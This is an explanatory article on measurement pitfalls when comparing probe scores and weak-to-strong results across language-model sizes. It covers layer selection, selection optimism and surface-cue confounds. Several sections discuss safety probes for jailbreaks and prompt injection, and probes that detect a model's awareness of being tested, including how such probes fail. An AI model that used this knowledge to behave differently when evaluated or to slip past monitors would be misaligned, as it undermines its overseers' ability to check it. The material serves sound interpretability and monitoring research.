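# Measurement pitfalls in comparing concept representations across model sizes

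## What is claimed about concepts and model size, and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers often release a model in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. A model labelled 7B has about seven billion of them. For several years, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, have investigated whether models represent concepts like truth or harm in a form that an outside tool can detect. This work has led to claims that larger models represent such concepts more readably, and that they more easily learn the concept their trainers intend when the training labels contain mistakes.

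Both claims matter for safety. Developers run detectors that need little compute on the internal states of deployed models to flag harmful requests, and they want to know whether those detectors will get better or worse as the models grow. People may also have to supervise models on tasks where human judgement is unreliable, and it would help if a stronger model could perform correctly despite its supervisor's errors. The evidence for the two claims is the score of a small classifier and the share of a performance gap that a model recovers. Either number can change with model size for reasons unrelated to the concept.

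### Activations, layers and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from those of the layer below, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Larger models usually have more layers and longer activations. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5B model has 24 layers and activations of 896 numbers, while the 72B model has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers. Layer 20 is near the top of the small model but a quarter of the way up the large one, so comparisons across sizes often use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a share of the total number of layers.

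A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as true or false, from activations. To build one, a researcher runs labelled statements through the model, records the activation of one token at one layer for each statement, and fits the classifier to those records. Most researchers take the last token, because in these models a token receives information only from the tokens before it, and the last one can therefore reflect the whole sentence. A linear probe gives each number in the activation a weight and adds up the results. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard version:

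p(true) = σ( w · (h − μ) )

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, w is the list of weights, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other, researchers call it a truth direction.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes construct a concept themselves instead of finding it in the model. They replaced the trained parameters of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.50 is guessing. On the trained model, all four scored 1.0. What these probes pick up therefore comes from training, though this result alone doesn't show that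 it is truth.

The score in that test is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The probe error is 1 minus the AUROC, here 0.25. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order.

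### Truth directions in small and large models

The claim that truth becomes linearly readable as models get larger goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). They used Llama-2, an earlier Meta model family, at 7B, 13B and 70B, and wrote sets of simple statements that the models could be expected to judge correctly. One set places cities in countries, another translates Spanish words, and another compares two numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Other sets negate these statements or join two of them with "and" or "or". All sentences in a set follow the same template, but topic and grammar both change from set to set.

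Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two sets and tested them on the rest. They used three methods to find a direction. The simplest, which they call a mass-mean probe, takes the line from the average activation of false statements to the average activation of true ones. Accuracy on the unseen sets was higher in the larger models. At 13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons, half phrased with "larger" and half with "smaller", labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with all three methods. This transfer is striking because number comparisons and Spanish translations have little in common except that statements of either kind can be true or false.

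Marks and Tegmark also plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variation. In the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface traits, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along a common direction. They interpret this as a progression from small models that represent surface characteristics of the input to larger ones that represent increasingly general concepts, perhaps including truth. In between, they expect features such as "close association", as between Beijing and China. Such a feature would correlate perfectly with truth on statements like "Beijing is in China" and inversely on statements like "Beijing is not in China".

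The plots are weaker evidence than the transfer scores because they show only the largest variation, and a truth direction could exist in the 7B model without being prominent. Marks and Tegmark also pushed activations along a probe's direction and measured how far the model's verdict on a statement moved, with 0 for no effect and 1 for a full reversal. For turning "false" into "true", a direction that logistic regression found on the city statements scored 0.13 at 13B and 0.55 at 70B, while the mass-mean direction from the same statements scored 0.77 at 13B and 0.58 at 70B. Whether influence appears to grow or shrink with size therefore depends on the method used to find the direction.

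The experiments largely rule out the alternative explanation that the probes detect likely text. In the negated Spanish set, truth correlates at −0.89 with the probability that the 70B model assigns to a statement, so a detector of likely text should fail there. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did perform worse than chance on sets of this sort. The experiments could not separate truth from "commonly believed", because all the statements are uncontroversial, and they covered only three models from one family.

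In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a plausible account of how a truth direction could arise in a system that only predicts text. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. Distinguishing the two kinds of passage improves next-word prediction on such data. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps but learned to separate true from false linearly only much later. This result concerns training time, not model size, but it shows that a network can store facts for a while without having a readable truth direction.

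### A law for probe error

Three models are too few to show how fast anything changes with size. In the most extensive measurement so far, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models, which have only been pretrained. These come from five families: seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B, four each of Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma-4, three of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3.

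On many existing safety datasets, a probe is either nearly perfect after 32 examples or still improving when the examples run out. Wu and Wei therefore built six new datasets with up to a million labelled examples each. All six consist of minimal pairs, where the two examples have opposite labels and differ only in the words that decide the label.

| Dataset | Same in both examples | What decides the label |
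|---|---|---|
| Truth | Subject and sentence template | The object: Bruce Darnell served in the "United States Army" (true) or the "United States Marine Corps" (false) |
| Sycophancy | The user's phrasing and the assistant's agreement | Whether the claim the user makes is false |
| Policy violation | A piece of content and a question about it | The policy clause shown beside the content |
| General harm | Most of the words of a request | A few words, such as "twenty pound notes" against "stage money notes" |
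| Jailbreak | A text designed to make a model comply, or an encoding | The request inside it |
| Prompt injection | An e-mail, web page or other data that an AI agent reads | The request planted in it |

They trained two types of probe on every model. The last-token probe is linear and reads one layer at the final token. The other, which they call CC++ after the safety classifier it comes from, reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores along the text and keeps the highest. They trained each probe on ten label counts, from 32 to one million, with three repetitions, and tested it on a fixed set of 36,000 examples.

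With a million labels, the CC++ probe's error on the truth dataset falls from 0.18 on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the 72B one. The seven sizes lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which is the mark of a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

In the formula E = A·N^(−α), E is the probe error and N is the number of parameters in billions. A is the predicted error for a model with one billion parameters, here 0.147, and α sets how steeply the error falls, here 0.216. Doubling the model size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86. The predicted error is 0.17 for the smallest model and 0.058 for the largest, and every measured error is within 0.012 of its predicted value. The pattern is clearer in error than in AUROC, which rises from 0.82 to 0.944 and curves towards 1, so the later gains seem to level off.

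Larger models have lower error in all 30 combinations of six tasks and five model families, with both probe types, though the slope varies considerably between families. The range of sizes is still modest. All the results come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and only the Qwen2.5 family spans more than about a twelvefold range in size.

### Three things "easier to read" can mean

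Marks and Tegmark found that larger models are easier to read, as did Wu and Wei, but they were mostly measuring different things. A probe on a larger model might reach a higher final score when labels are plentiful, need fewer labels to reach a given score, or transfer better, keeping its accuracy on kinds of data it was not trained on. People who cite these results tend to treat the three as the same, but a larger model can improve on one without improving on the others.

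The size law concerns the final score. For the number of labels, Wu and Wei counted how many examples the CC++ probe needs to bring its error on truth down to 0.20, which was 310,000 on the 0.5B model and 480 on the 72B model. This ratio of about 650 partly reflects the final score, because the small model's error never gets much below 0.18, and the last part of a learning curve takes many labels. A fairer measure is the number of labels a model needs to get halfway from guessing to its own best error. That gives about 8,200 and 240, a ratio of 34. Larger models need fewer labels on this measure too, but which of two neighbouring sizes is "easier to read" can depend on the target error. The 32B model needs more labels than the 14B model to reach an error of 0.20 (4,700 against 2,100), but fewer to reach 0.10 (9,900 against 17,000).

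A probe can score almost perfectly on statements of the form it was trained on and still fail completely on another form. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, classifying true statements as false and false ones as true, as a probe that detected close association rather than truth would. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms. Testing only on the training form would have given layers 4 and 16 similar scores.

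In a newer study of transfer and model size than Marks and Tegmark's, Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements in six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes transferred in none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. The criterion was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. The models also differ in both generation and size. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred in four topics, as many as in the older 13B model and four more than in the older 7B model, which is only slightly smaller. Bao and colleagues therefore tie the result to a model's general capability, which is more careful than attributing it to size alone.

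The distinction between final score and transfer is a matter of degree. The statements in Wu and Wei's truth dataset cover 37 relations, such as place of burial or record label, and no relation appears in both the training and the test data. A good score therefore requires some transfer from one kind of fact to another, but not to negations or to any sentence that departs from the plain "subject, relation, object" form.

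### Learning from a weaker model's labels

The second large claim concerns training the model itself, without a probe. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a large model on a small model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The large model could learn to copy the labels, mistakes included. But if it already has a good internal representation of the task, the flawed labels may be enough to point it to the right concept, and it can then do better than the labels. The paper describes this as eliciting what the strong model already knows, so the experiment bears on how models represent concepts.

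The procedure takes three training runs. Researchers train a small model on correct labels and let it label fresh examples; this is the weak supervisor. They train a large model on those labels, mistakes and all, to get the strong student. Then they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, the strong ceiling, which stands for the best the large model can do. All three take the same test, and the performance gap recovered, or PGR, combines their scores:

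PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 0.60, the student 0.75 and the ceiling 0.90. The student has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.30 over its supervisor, so the PGR is 0.50. A student no better than its supervisor gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one worse than its supervisor gets a negative number. Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Later work has kept the definition; *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the same three steps and fraction.

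PGR is a ratio of differences, so it is harder to interpret than an accuracy. If the supervisor stays at 0.60 and the student at 0.75, but the ceiling is now 0.80, the PGR becomes 0.75 even though the student's score has not changed. When someone reports that PGR rises with student size, the student's score and the ceiling have usually both changed, and PGR alone doesn't show which change caused the rise.

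### When a measurement error matters

Every probe score and PGR contains some error. For a claim about model size, it matters most whether that error is the same at every size. For example, a flaw in the method might slightly increase the probe error of both a small model and a large one.

| Effect on the trend | True error, small and large | Added by the flaw | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
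| None | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.23 and 0.13 |
| Exaggerated | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.08 and 0.02 | 0.28 and 0.12 |
| Hidden | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.00 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Created | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.08 and 0.02 | 0.23 and 0.17 |

In the top row, both reported scores are wrong, but the difference between them, 0.10, is correct. In the bottom row, a reader would wrongly conclude that scores improve with model size.

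A flaw counts as "the same at every size" only if it is constant on the scale used for the comparison. Adding 0.03 to every error leaves the differences between models unchanged but alters the ratios, and a power law describes ratios. In the top row, the true error halves, but the reported error shrinks only by a factor of 1.77. If the large model has ten times as many parameters as the small one, the estimated exponent α is 0.25 instead of 0.30. The exponent is correct only if the flaw multiplies the error by the same factor at every size.

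Reading a model's last layer is a common shortcut, but Wu and Wei find that it is never the best layer in Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labels, the shortcut raises the last-token probe's error by 0.084 on the 0.5B model and 0.018 on the 72B model, so someone who always used it would overstate the drop in error between the two by 0.066. These increases are both roughly 30% of the probe's error with a million labels, which is about 0.26 on the small model and 0.06 on the large one. The shortcut would therefore probably have little effect on the exponent.

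A bias can substantially inflate a score without much changing the score's trend with model size. Researchers often try every layer and report the best score, which overstates the result because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Deeper models have more layers to choose from, so this bias could also inflate trends with size. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tested this on an earlier scaling result covering 15 models. Layer selection bias accounted for 30% of the reported value in the median model, but it hardly grew with size. Subtracting it lowered the correlation between the reported statistic and parameter count only from 0.600 to 0.561. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes for information about the characters in a word, the same bias added between 0.001 and 0.019 to accuracy, depending on the task, and was slightly smaller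 in deeper models in most tasks.

The same problem can affect PGR through any of its three terms. Suppose a supervisor that scores 0.60 trains two students. The smaller student scores 0.70 against a ceiling of 0.80, and the larger scores 0.75 against a ceiling of 0.90, so both have a PGR of 0.50. If the researchers stop the larger model's ceiling run too early and it reaches only 0.85, the larger student's PGR rises to 0.60. The larger model then appears to learn better from flawed labels than the smaller one, but only because the researchers undertrained the model that set its ceiling.

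## Choosing the layer to read

A last-token probe reads a single layer, and no layer of a 24-layer model obviously corresponds to layer 50 of an 80-layer model. Researchers usually read the last layer, read the layer at a fixed relative depth, or try many layers and report the best result. All three methods can bias a comparison between model sizes, though by very different amounts.

### The last layer

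The last layer is a convenient reference point because every model has one. Wu and Wei measured how much using it raises the error by running the last-token probe on every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models, with the truth dataset and 100,000 labels. At the first layer, the error is between 0.40 and 0.48, which is close to guessing. At every size, it falls to a minimum well before the last layer and then rises again.

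| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Extra error at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.018 |

The overstatement of 0.066 between 0.5B and 72B comes from the last column. Nearly all of it (0.063) arises between 1.5B and 14B, and from 14B to 32B the last-layer rule would slightly understate the gain. The distortion therefore depends on which sizes a researcher compares.

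Wu and Wei's probe reads a formatting token between the statement and the model's reply. The last layer has to turn this token's activation into a prediction of the next token, and information about truth that doesn't help with this prediction may become harder to read. That would explain why the error rises towards the last layer, but not why it rises more in small models. The distance from the best layer to the last can't explain the difference, since it is 8 layers in the 0.5B model and 16 in the 72B one. Larger models have longer activations, which may leave more room for information that doesn't help predict the next token, but the sweep doesn't test this.

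### A fixed relative depth

In the same sweep, the best layer for reading truth stays at about the same relative depth as the models grow, always between 64% and 80% of the way up. Reading every model at 70% would therefore come within 10 percentage points of the best depth each time, so this rule should treat the seven models roughly alike.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, seems to behave differently. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) probed 11 models. For each layer, Manek used 203 pairs of prompts and subtracted the average activation on prompts labelled as ordinary use from the average on prompts labelled as tests. Manek then used the resulting direction to rank 400 other prompts, half of them tests.

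| Model | Relative depth of the best layer | AUROC there |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.031 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.885 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.976 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.304 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.375 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.694 |

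In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer to probe moves from late to early as model size increases, except in the smallest Qwen model. A probe fixed at a relative depth of 0.96 would be at the best layer for the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models but far from it for the 14B and 32B models, so evaluation awareness would seem to weaken with size. If the probe were fixed at 0.03 instead, evaluation awareness could seem to strengthen with size in the same models.

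The best-scoring probe in the 14B model probably picks up vocabulary. It reads activations at a depth of 0.021, which is the first of the model's 48 layers, and Manek records them before the layer's attention step, which brings in information from other tokens. Each activation is therefore still the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token as it enters the model, whatever the surrounding text. The average of these embeddings over a prompt depends only on which tokens the prompt contains, not on their order or context. For the 14B model, this is a simpler explanation than Manek's cautious suggestion that larger models may represent the test setting more abstractly and therefore make it available sooner. In the 32B model, the best layer comes after a single layer of processing.

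If so, the concept may not have moved. A model could have two peaks of similar height, an early one based on vocabulary and a later one based on context, and the best layer would jump from one to the other when the lower peak became the higher. With 400 prompts, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.025, so chance alone could sometimes determine which peak is higher. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, also found that Qwen2.5-32B peaked at layer 2 and the newer Gemma-3-27B at layer 3. But both measurements used the same prompt pairs and the same 400 test prompts, so the agreement doesn't show that the early peak would appear with other material.

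Other work reports the opposite shift. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the best probe layer tends to be deeper in larger models, and therefore selects a layer separately for each of its two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Because these findings conflict, researchers can't assume that the best depth for a new concept is stable without checking it at each model size.

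Even for truth, the stable depth in Qwen2.5 holds for plain factual sentences under one prompt. Poulis and colleagues found that in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truth becomes readable in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but much later for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and for statements about how many cities in a list belong to a country. When the model is asked whether the statement is correct, truth becomes readable even later, and for sums with one or two operations the probes reach their best scores only in the final layers.

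The truth direction also changes with depth. Poulis and colleagues compared a general direction, which separates true from false in all statements, with a polarity-dependent one, which reverses when a statement contains "not". At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 9%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction accounts for the larger share. An earlier study that looked only at layer 12 concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues regard this two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing.

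Comparing models at the same relative depth can make such a transition produce a false trend with model size. Suppose a small model completes the transition 60% of the way through its layers and a large one completes it 40% of the way through. At 50% depth, a probe trained on plain statements would fail on negations in the small model and succeed in the large one, even though both models have a general truth direction a few layers later.

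Bao and colleagues found that probes transfer to negations more often in larger and newer Llama models, but this result may also depend on which layer they read. They chose the layer where true and false statements differ most relative to the variation within each group, and Poulis and colleagues show that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. In Llama-2-7B, probes failed to transfer in all six topics, but they might transfer at another layer.

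### The best layer

Testing every layer avoids the problem of a moving peak but introduces selection optimism, the amount by which the best observed score exceeds what the same layer would score on fresh data. Suppose every layer of a model has a true accuracy of 0.80 and a researcher tests each on 200 items. Random variation in the choice of test items gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 0.028. If this variation were independent across layers, the highest of 24 scores would on average be 1.95 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of 80 scores 2.43.

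| Test set and layers | Best of 24 layers | Best of 80 layers | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, independent layers | 0.855 | 0.869 | 0.014 |
| 200 items, correlation of 0.9 between layers | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.004 |
| 36,000 items, independent layers | 0.804 | 0.805 | 0.001 |

In the top row, both models look more than five points better than they are, but the false gain between them is only 1.4 points. The expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws, so most of the overestimate is the same for both models and cancels in the comparison. This false gain would give an exponent of about 0.02 if fitted as a power law in the error between 0.5B and 72B, less than a tenth of the 0.216 that Wu and Wei measured on truth.

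The middle row is closer to real models. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and all the probes are tested on the same 200 items. A confusingly worded statement tends to lower every layer's score, which shifts the whole curve without favouring any one layer. If every pair of layers has the same correlation ρ, the optimism is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which is about a third for ρ = 0.9.

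Only layers near the top of the curve have a realistic chance of being selected, which further reduces the number of candidates. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicts from a model's activations whether the code it is about to write will be correct. Over 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks, the selection procedure picked layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, and the layers next to layer 30 score almost the same as it does. The selected layer's score is therefore only slightly inflated, but the position of the best layer is uncertain. A claim that the best layer moves with model size needs a range for each model's best depth, and Manek's table doesn't give one.

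Choosing the best layer inflates its score, which matters most when the signal is weak. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers and a best AUROC of 0.586. If all 46 contained only independent noise, the best would average about 0.564 on Manek's 400 prompts. Correlation between layers would lower that figure, so the model probably has some signal, but the location of a peak this low means little.

Chaudhary and colleagues added another source of upward bias to the rule. They scored each layer by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, reported the layer with the largest distance for each of 15 models, and concluded from these values that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. This score counts noise in either direction as signal. If every layer were independent noise, the expected largest distance on 400 prompts would be about 0.065 for 24 layers and about 0.077 for 80 layers.

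The more serious flaw is that a probe gets a perfect score if all its answers are backwards. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes from layers 4 to 10 that rank negated statements in the wrong order would get nearly perfect scores.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured selection optimism directly, in models of the brain's electrical activity. They computed

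π = (best test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer that was best on validation data)

Over 36 combinations, π averaged 0.034, with a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of them, choosing the layer on the test data also reversed the answer to whether an inner layer beats the output layer. That comparison favors inner layers, because the best of all layers on the test data can never score below the last one. Part of π may reflect real differences between people, since several benchmarks use different people for validation and testing. Even so, these values suggest that the small figures from language models may not hold for small or varied test sets.

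### Choosing on held-out data

Held-out layer selection removes most of this luck by choosing the layer on data that doesn't supply the reported score. The procedure in *Character Information in Language Models* has five steps:

1. Take 12 evenly spaced layers from every model, from the token embeddings to the last layer.
2. Divide the examples into three groups, called folds, keeping all examples about the same word together.
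3. For each layer and each fold, train a probe on the other two folds and score it on this one.
4. For each fold, find the layer with the highest average score on the other two folds, and record that layer's score on the fold itself.
5. Average the three recorded scores.

A small invented example with three layers shows the difference.

| Layer | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
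| A | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The best-layer rule picks layer C, with an accuracy of 0.82. Held-out selection picks a layer for each fold using the average accuracy on the other two. C has the best average on folds 2 and 3, and it scores 0.79 on fold 1. C also has the best average on folds 1 and 3, and it scores 0.81 on fold 2. But layer A has the best average on folds 1 and 2, and it scores 0.79 on fold 3. The reported accuracy is the mean of these three scores, 0.797. It is lower than 0.82 because C led only through a lucky score on fold 3, which held-out selection doesn't use when choosing the layer for that fold.

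In the actual experiments on 16 models, the optimism ranges from 0.001 to 0.019, and its correlation with the number of layers ranges from −0.57 to +0.48 across tasks. The researchers committed in advance to restating their preliminary results if the optimism exceeded 0.03 and this correlation exceeded 0.5.

This is good evidence that layer selection didn't create their size trend, but it doesn't test the effect of giving deeper models more candidate layers, because every model contributed 12. A preliminary version of the analysis comes closer, since it took the maximum over every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more candidates. Average accuracy per task changed by at most 0.021 between the two versions.

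The procedure also leaks a little information from the test data into the choice of layer. The layer for fold 1 is chosen using scores on folds 2 and 3, but the probe tested on fold 2 was trained partly on fold 1. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* prevents this with nested cross-validation, which keeps the final test data out of both training and selection. A solution that needs less computation is to choose the layer by cross-validation within the training set and keep separate test sets for the final score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this over all 32 layers of its model, with both members of each matched pair in the same fold.

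A test set can influence the choice of layer even if the probe was not trained on it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests probes on kinds of attack and instruction that were absent from their training, but reports results from whichever layer scores best on that test. The paper states this openly, presents the result as the strongest readable signal in the model, and advises anyone deploying such a probe to choose the layer on a small separate set. Using a separate set is also safer when comparing model sizes, because the best score across layers is the one most likely to be inflated by chance.

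Comparisons are also safer when every model has the same number of candidate layers. In their main experiments, Wu and Wei choose the last-token probe's layer from five relative depths at every Qwen2.5 size, so the 72B model has no more candidates than the 0.5B one. (Their CC++ probe avoids the choice by reading every layer, but it then has more weights in larger models.) Three pairs of their models also differ in size but have the same number of layers, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B with 28 each, so extra layers to choose from can't explain a difference in error within a pair. Over six tasks, the last-token probe's error is lower in the larger model in all 18 comparisons. On average it is 0.60 times the smaller model's error, and the fitted size laws predict 0.59.

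Choosing a layer on held-out data still favours layers where the probe works well on the kinds of statements in that data. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain statements about cities score almost perfectly on such statements from layer 8 onward. A researcher who used these statements to choose a layer might well pick layer 9, where the probe still classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the researcher picked an early layer in one model and a middle layer in another, the models would appear to differ in how well their truth probes transfer. The selection set for every model size should therefore include negations, or whatever other forms the comparison is about.

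## Labels that can be guessed from the words

A surface cue is a feature of the wording that predicts the label without any grasp of the concept. For example, a harmful request is more likely than a harmless one to contain the word "bomb", so a classifier that only looks for such words can do well on a harm dataset. A probe can do well the same way, because activations encode the words along with whatever else the model computes. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify the input token very accurately from early-layer activations and partly regain that accuracy in later layers.

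Routine steps in building a dataset can introduce cues to the label. Researchers often take the harmful examples from one source and the harmless ones from another, and the two sources differ in phrasing, length and topic. When a language model writes the examples, it tends to use some words more often for one label than for the other. A sampling rule that balances one property can also unbalance another.

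### How a cue changes the trend

An easy cue in the words can hide differences between model sizes. Suppose a cue gives the right label for 98% of the examples and every model encodes it. A probe can then reach 98% accuracy on any model. Even if the concept itself is readable for 70% of examples in a small model and 90% in a large one, the reported gain can't exceed two points.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained harm probes on seven models between 4B and 72B. Each training set combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. On new examples from the same sources, the probes were right at least 98.8% of the time at every size. A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% in the same kind of test. The probes did far worse on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests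 from other sources. These are the results for probes whose harmful training examples came from a dataset called BeaverTailsEval:

| Model | Same sources | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 99.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.2% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
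| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

The first column has almost no room to show a size trend. The other two don't show that larger models represent harm worse. The collections behind those two columns contain only harmful requests, so accuracy is the share of requests that the probe flags. A probe with a badly placed threshold can flag few of them even if it ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

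Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes flagged at most 17%. This is strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, but much weaker evidence about what the models represent. The training data probably contained few harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so phrasing and harm predicted the labels about equally well, and a probe could score highly using either.

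When a probe relies on a cue that larger models encode better, its accuracy rises with model size. Suppose an older language model wrote most of the false statements in a truth dataset, and its style gives the right label for 90% of the examples. A probe can identify the style correctly from a small model's activations for 60% of the statements, and from a large model's for 95%. If the probe uses only style, its accuracy is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 58% on the small model and 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% on the large one. The entire 28-point gain comes from better encoding of style rather than truth.

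The power law for evaluation awareness that Chaudhary and colleagues reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* may be a real example of this problem. Tests for language models often have a format, such as multiple choice, that ordinary requests lack. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote ordinary requests in the format of a test, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on data in which format didn't predict the label misclassified 7.2%. These results don't compare model sizes, so they don't show whether better encoding of format produced the power law. Manek found that the law didn't hold within the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, where the best AUROC either fell with size or went up and down. Repeating the size comparison with Devbunova's paired training data would be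 more informative than testing another model family.

### Word-only floors

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that a probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Researchers have compared it with scores from always guessing the most common label, from simple word embeddings, and from a model with random parameters. For surface cues, the relevant baseline is the word-only floor, the best score reachable from the input's words alone.

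*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses a good method for measuring how well the text alone predicts the labels. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier as their probe, on the same folds, but with text features instead of activations. They tried single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length, and used the best of the four results as the baseline. Character sequences did best, so a baseline using only single words would have been too low.

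The words alone can account for most of a probe's score. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe is 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text describes, where guessing gives 10%. A classifier that uses only the words reaches 54.6%, and a probe on the token embeddings reaches 54.5%. The word classifier therefore achieves 44.6 of the first probe's 53.6 points above guessing without using any of the model's layers.

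If all models read the same texts, they share the same floor (the score achievable from the words alone), so subtracting it doesn't change the differences between models. The floor is still useful for separating the part of a trend that the words could explain from the part they can't. Suppose the floor is 0.80 and the probe scores 0.65 on a small model and 0.88 on a large one. The rise from 0.65 to 0.80 could come entirely from larger models encoding the words in a form that suits a linear probe. Only the rise from 0.80 to 0.88 requires another explanation.

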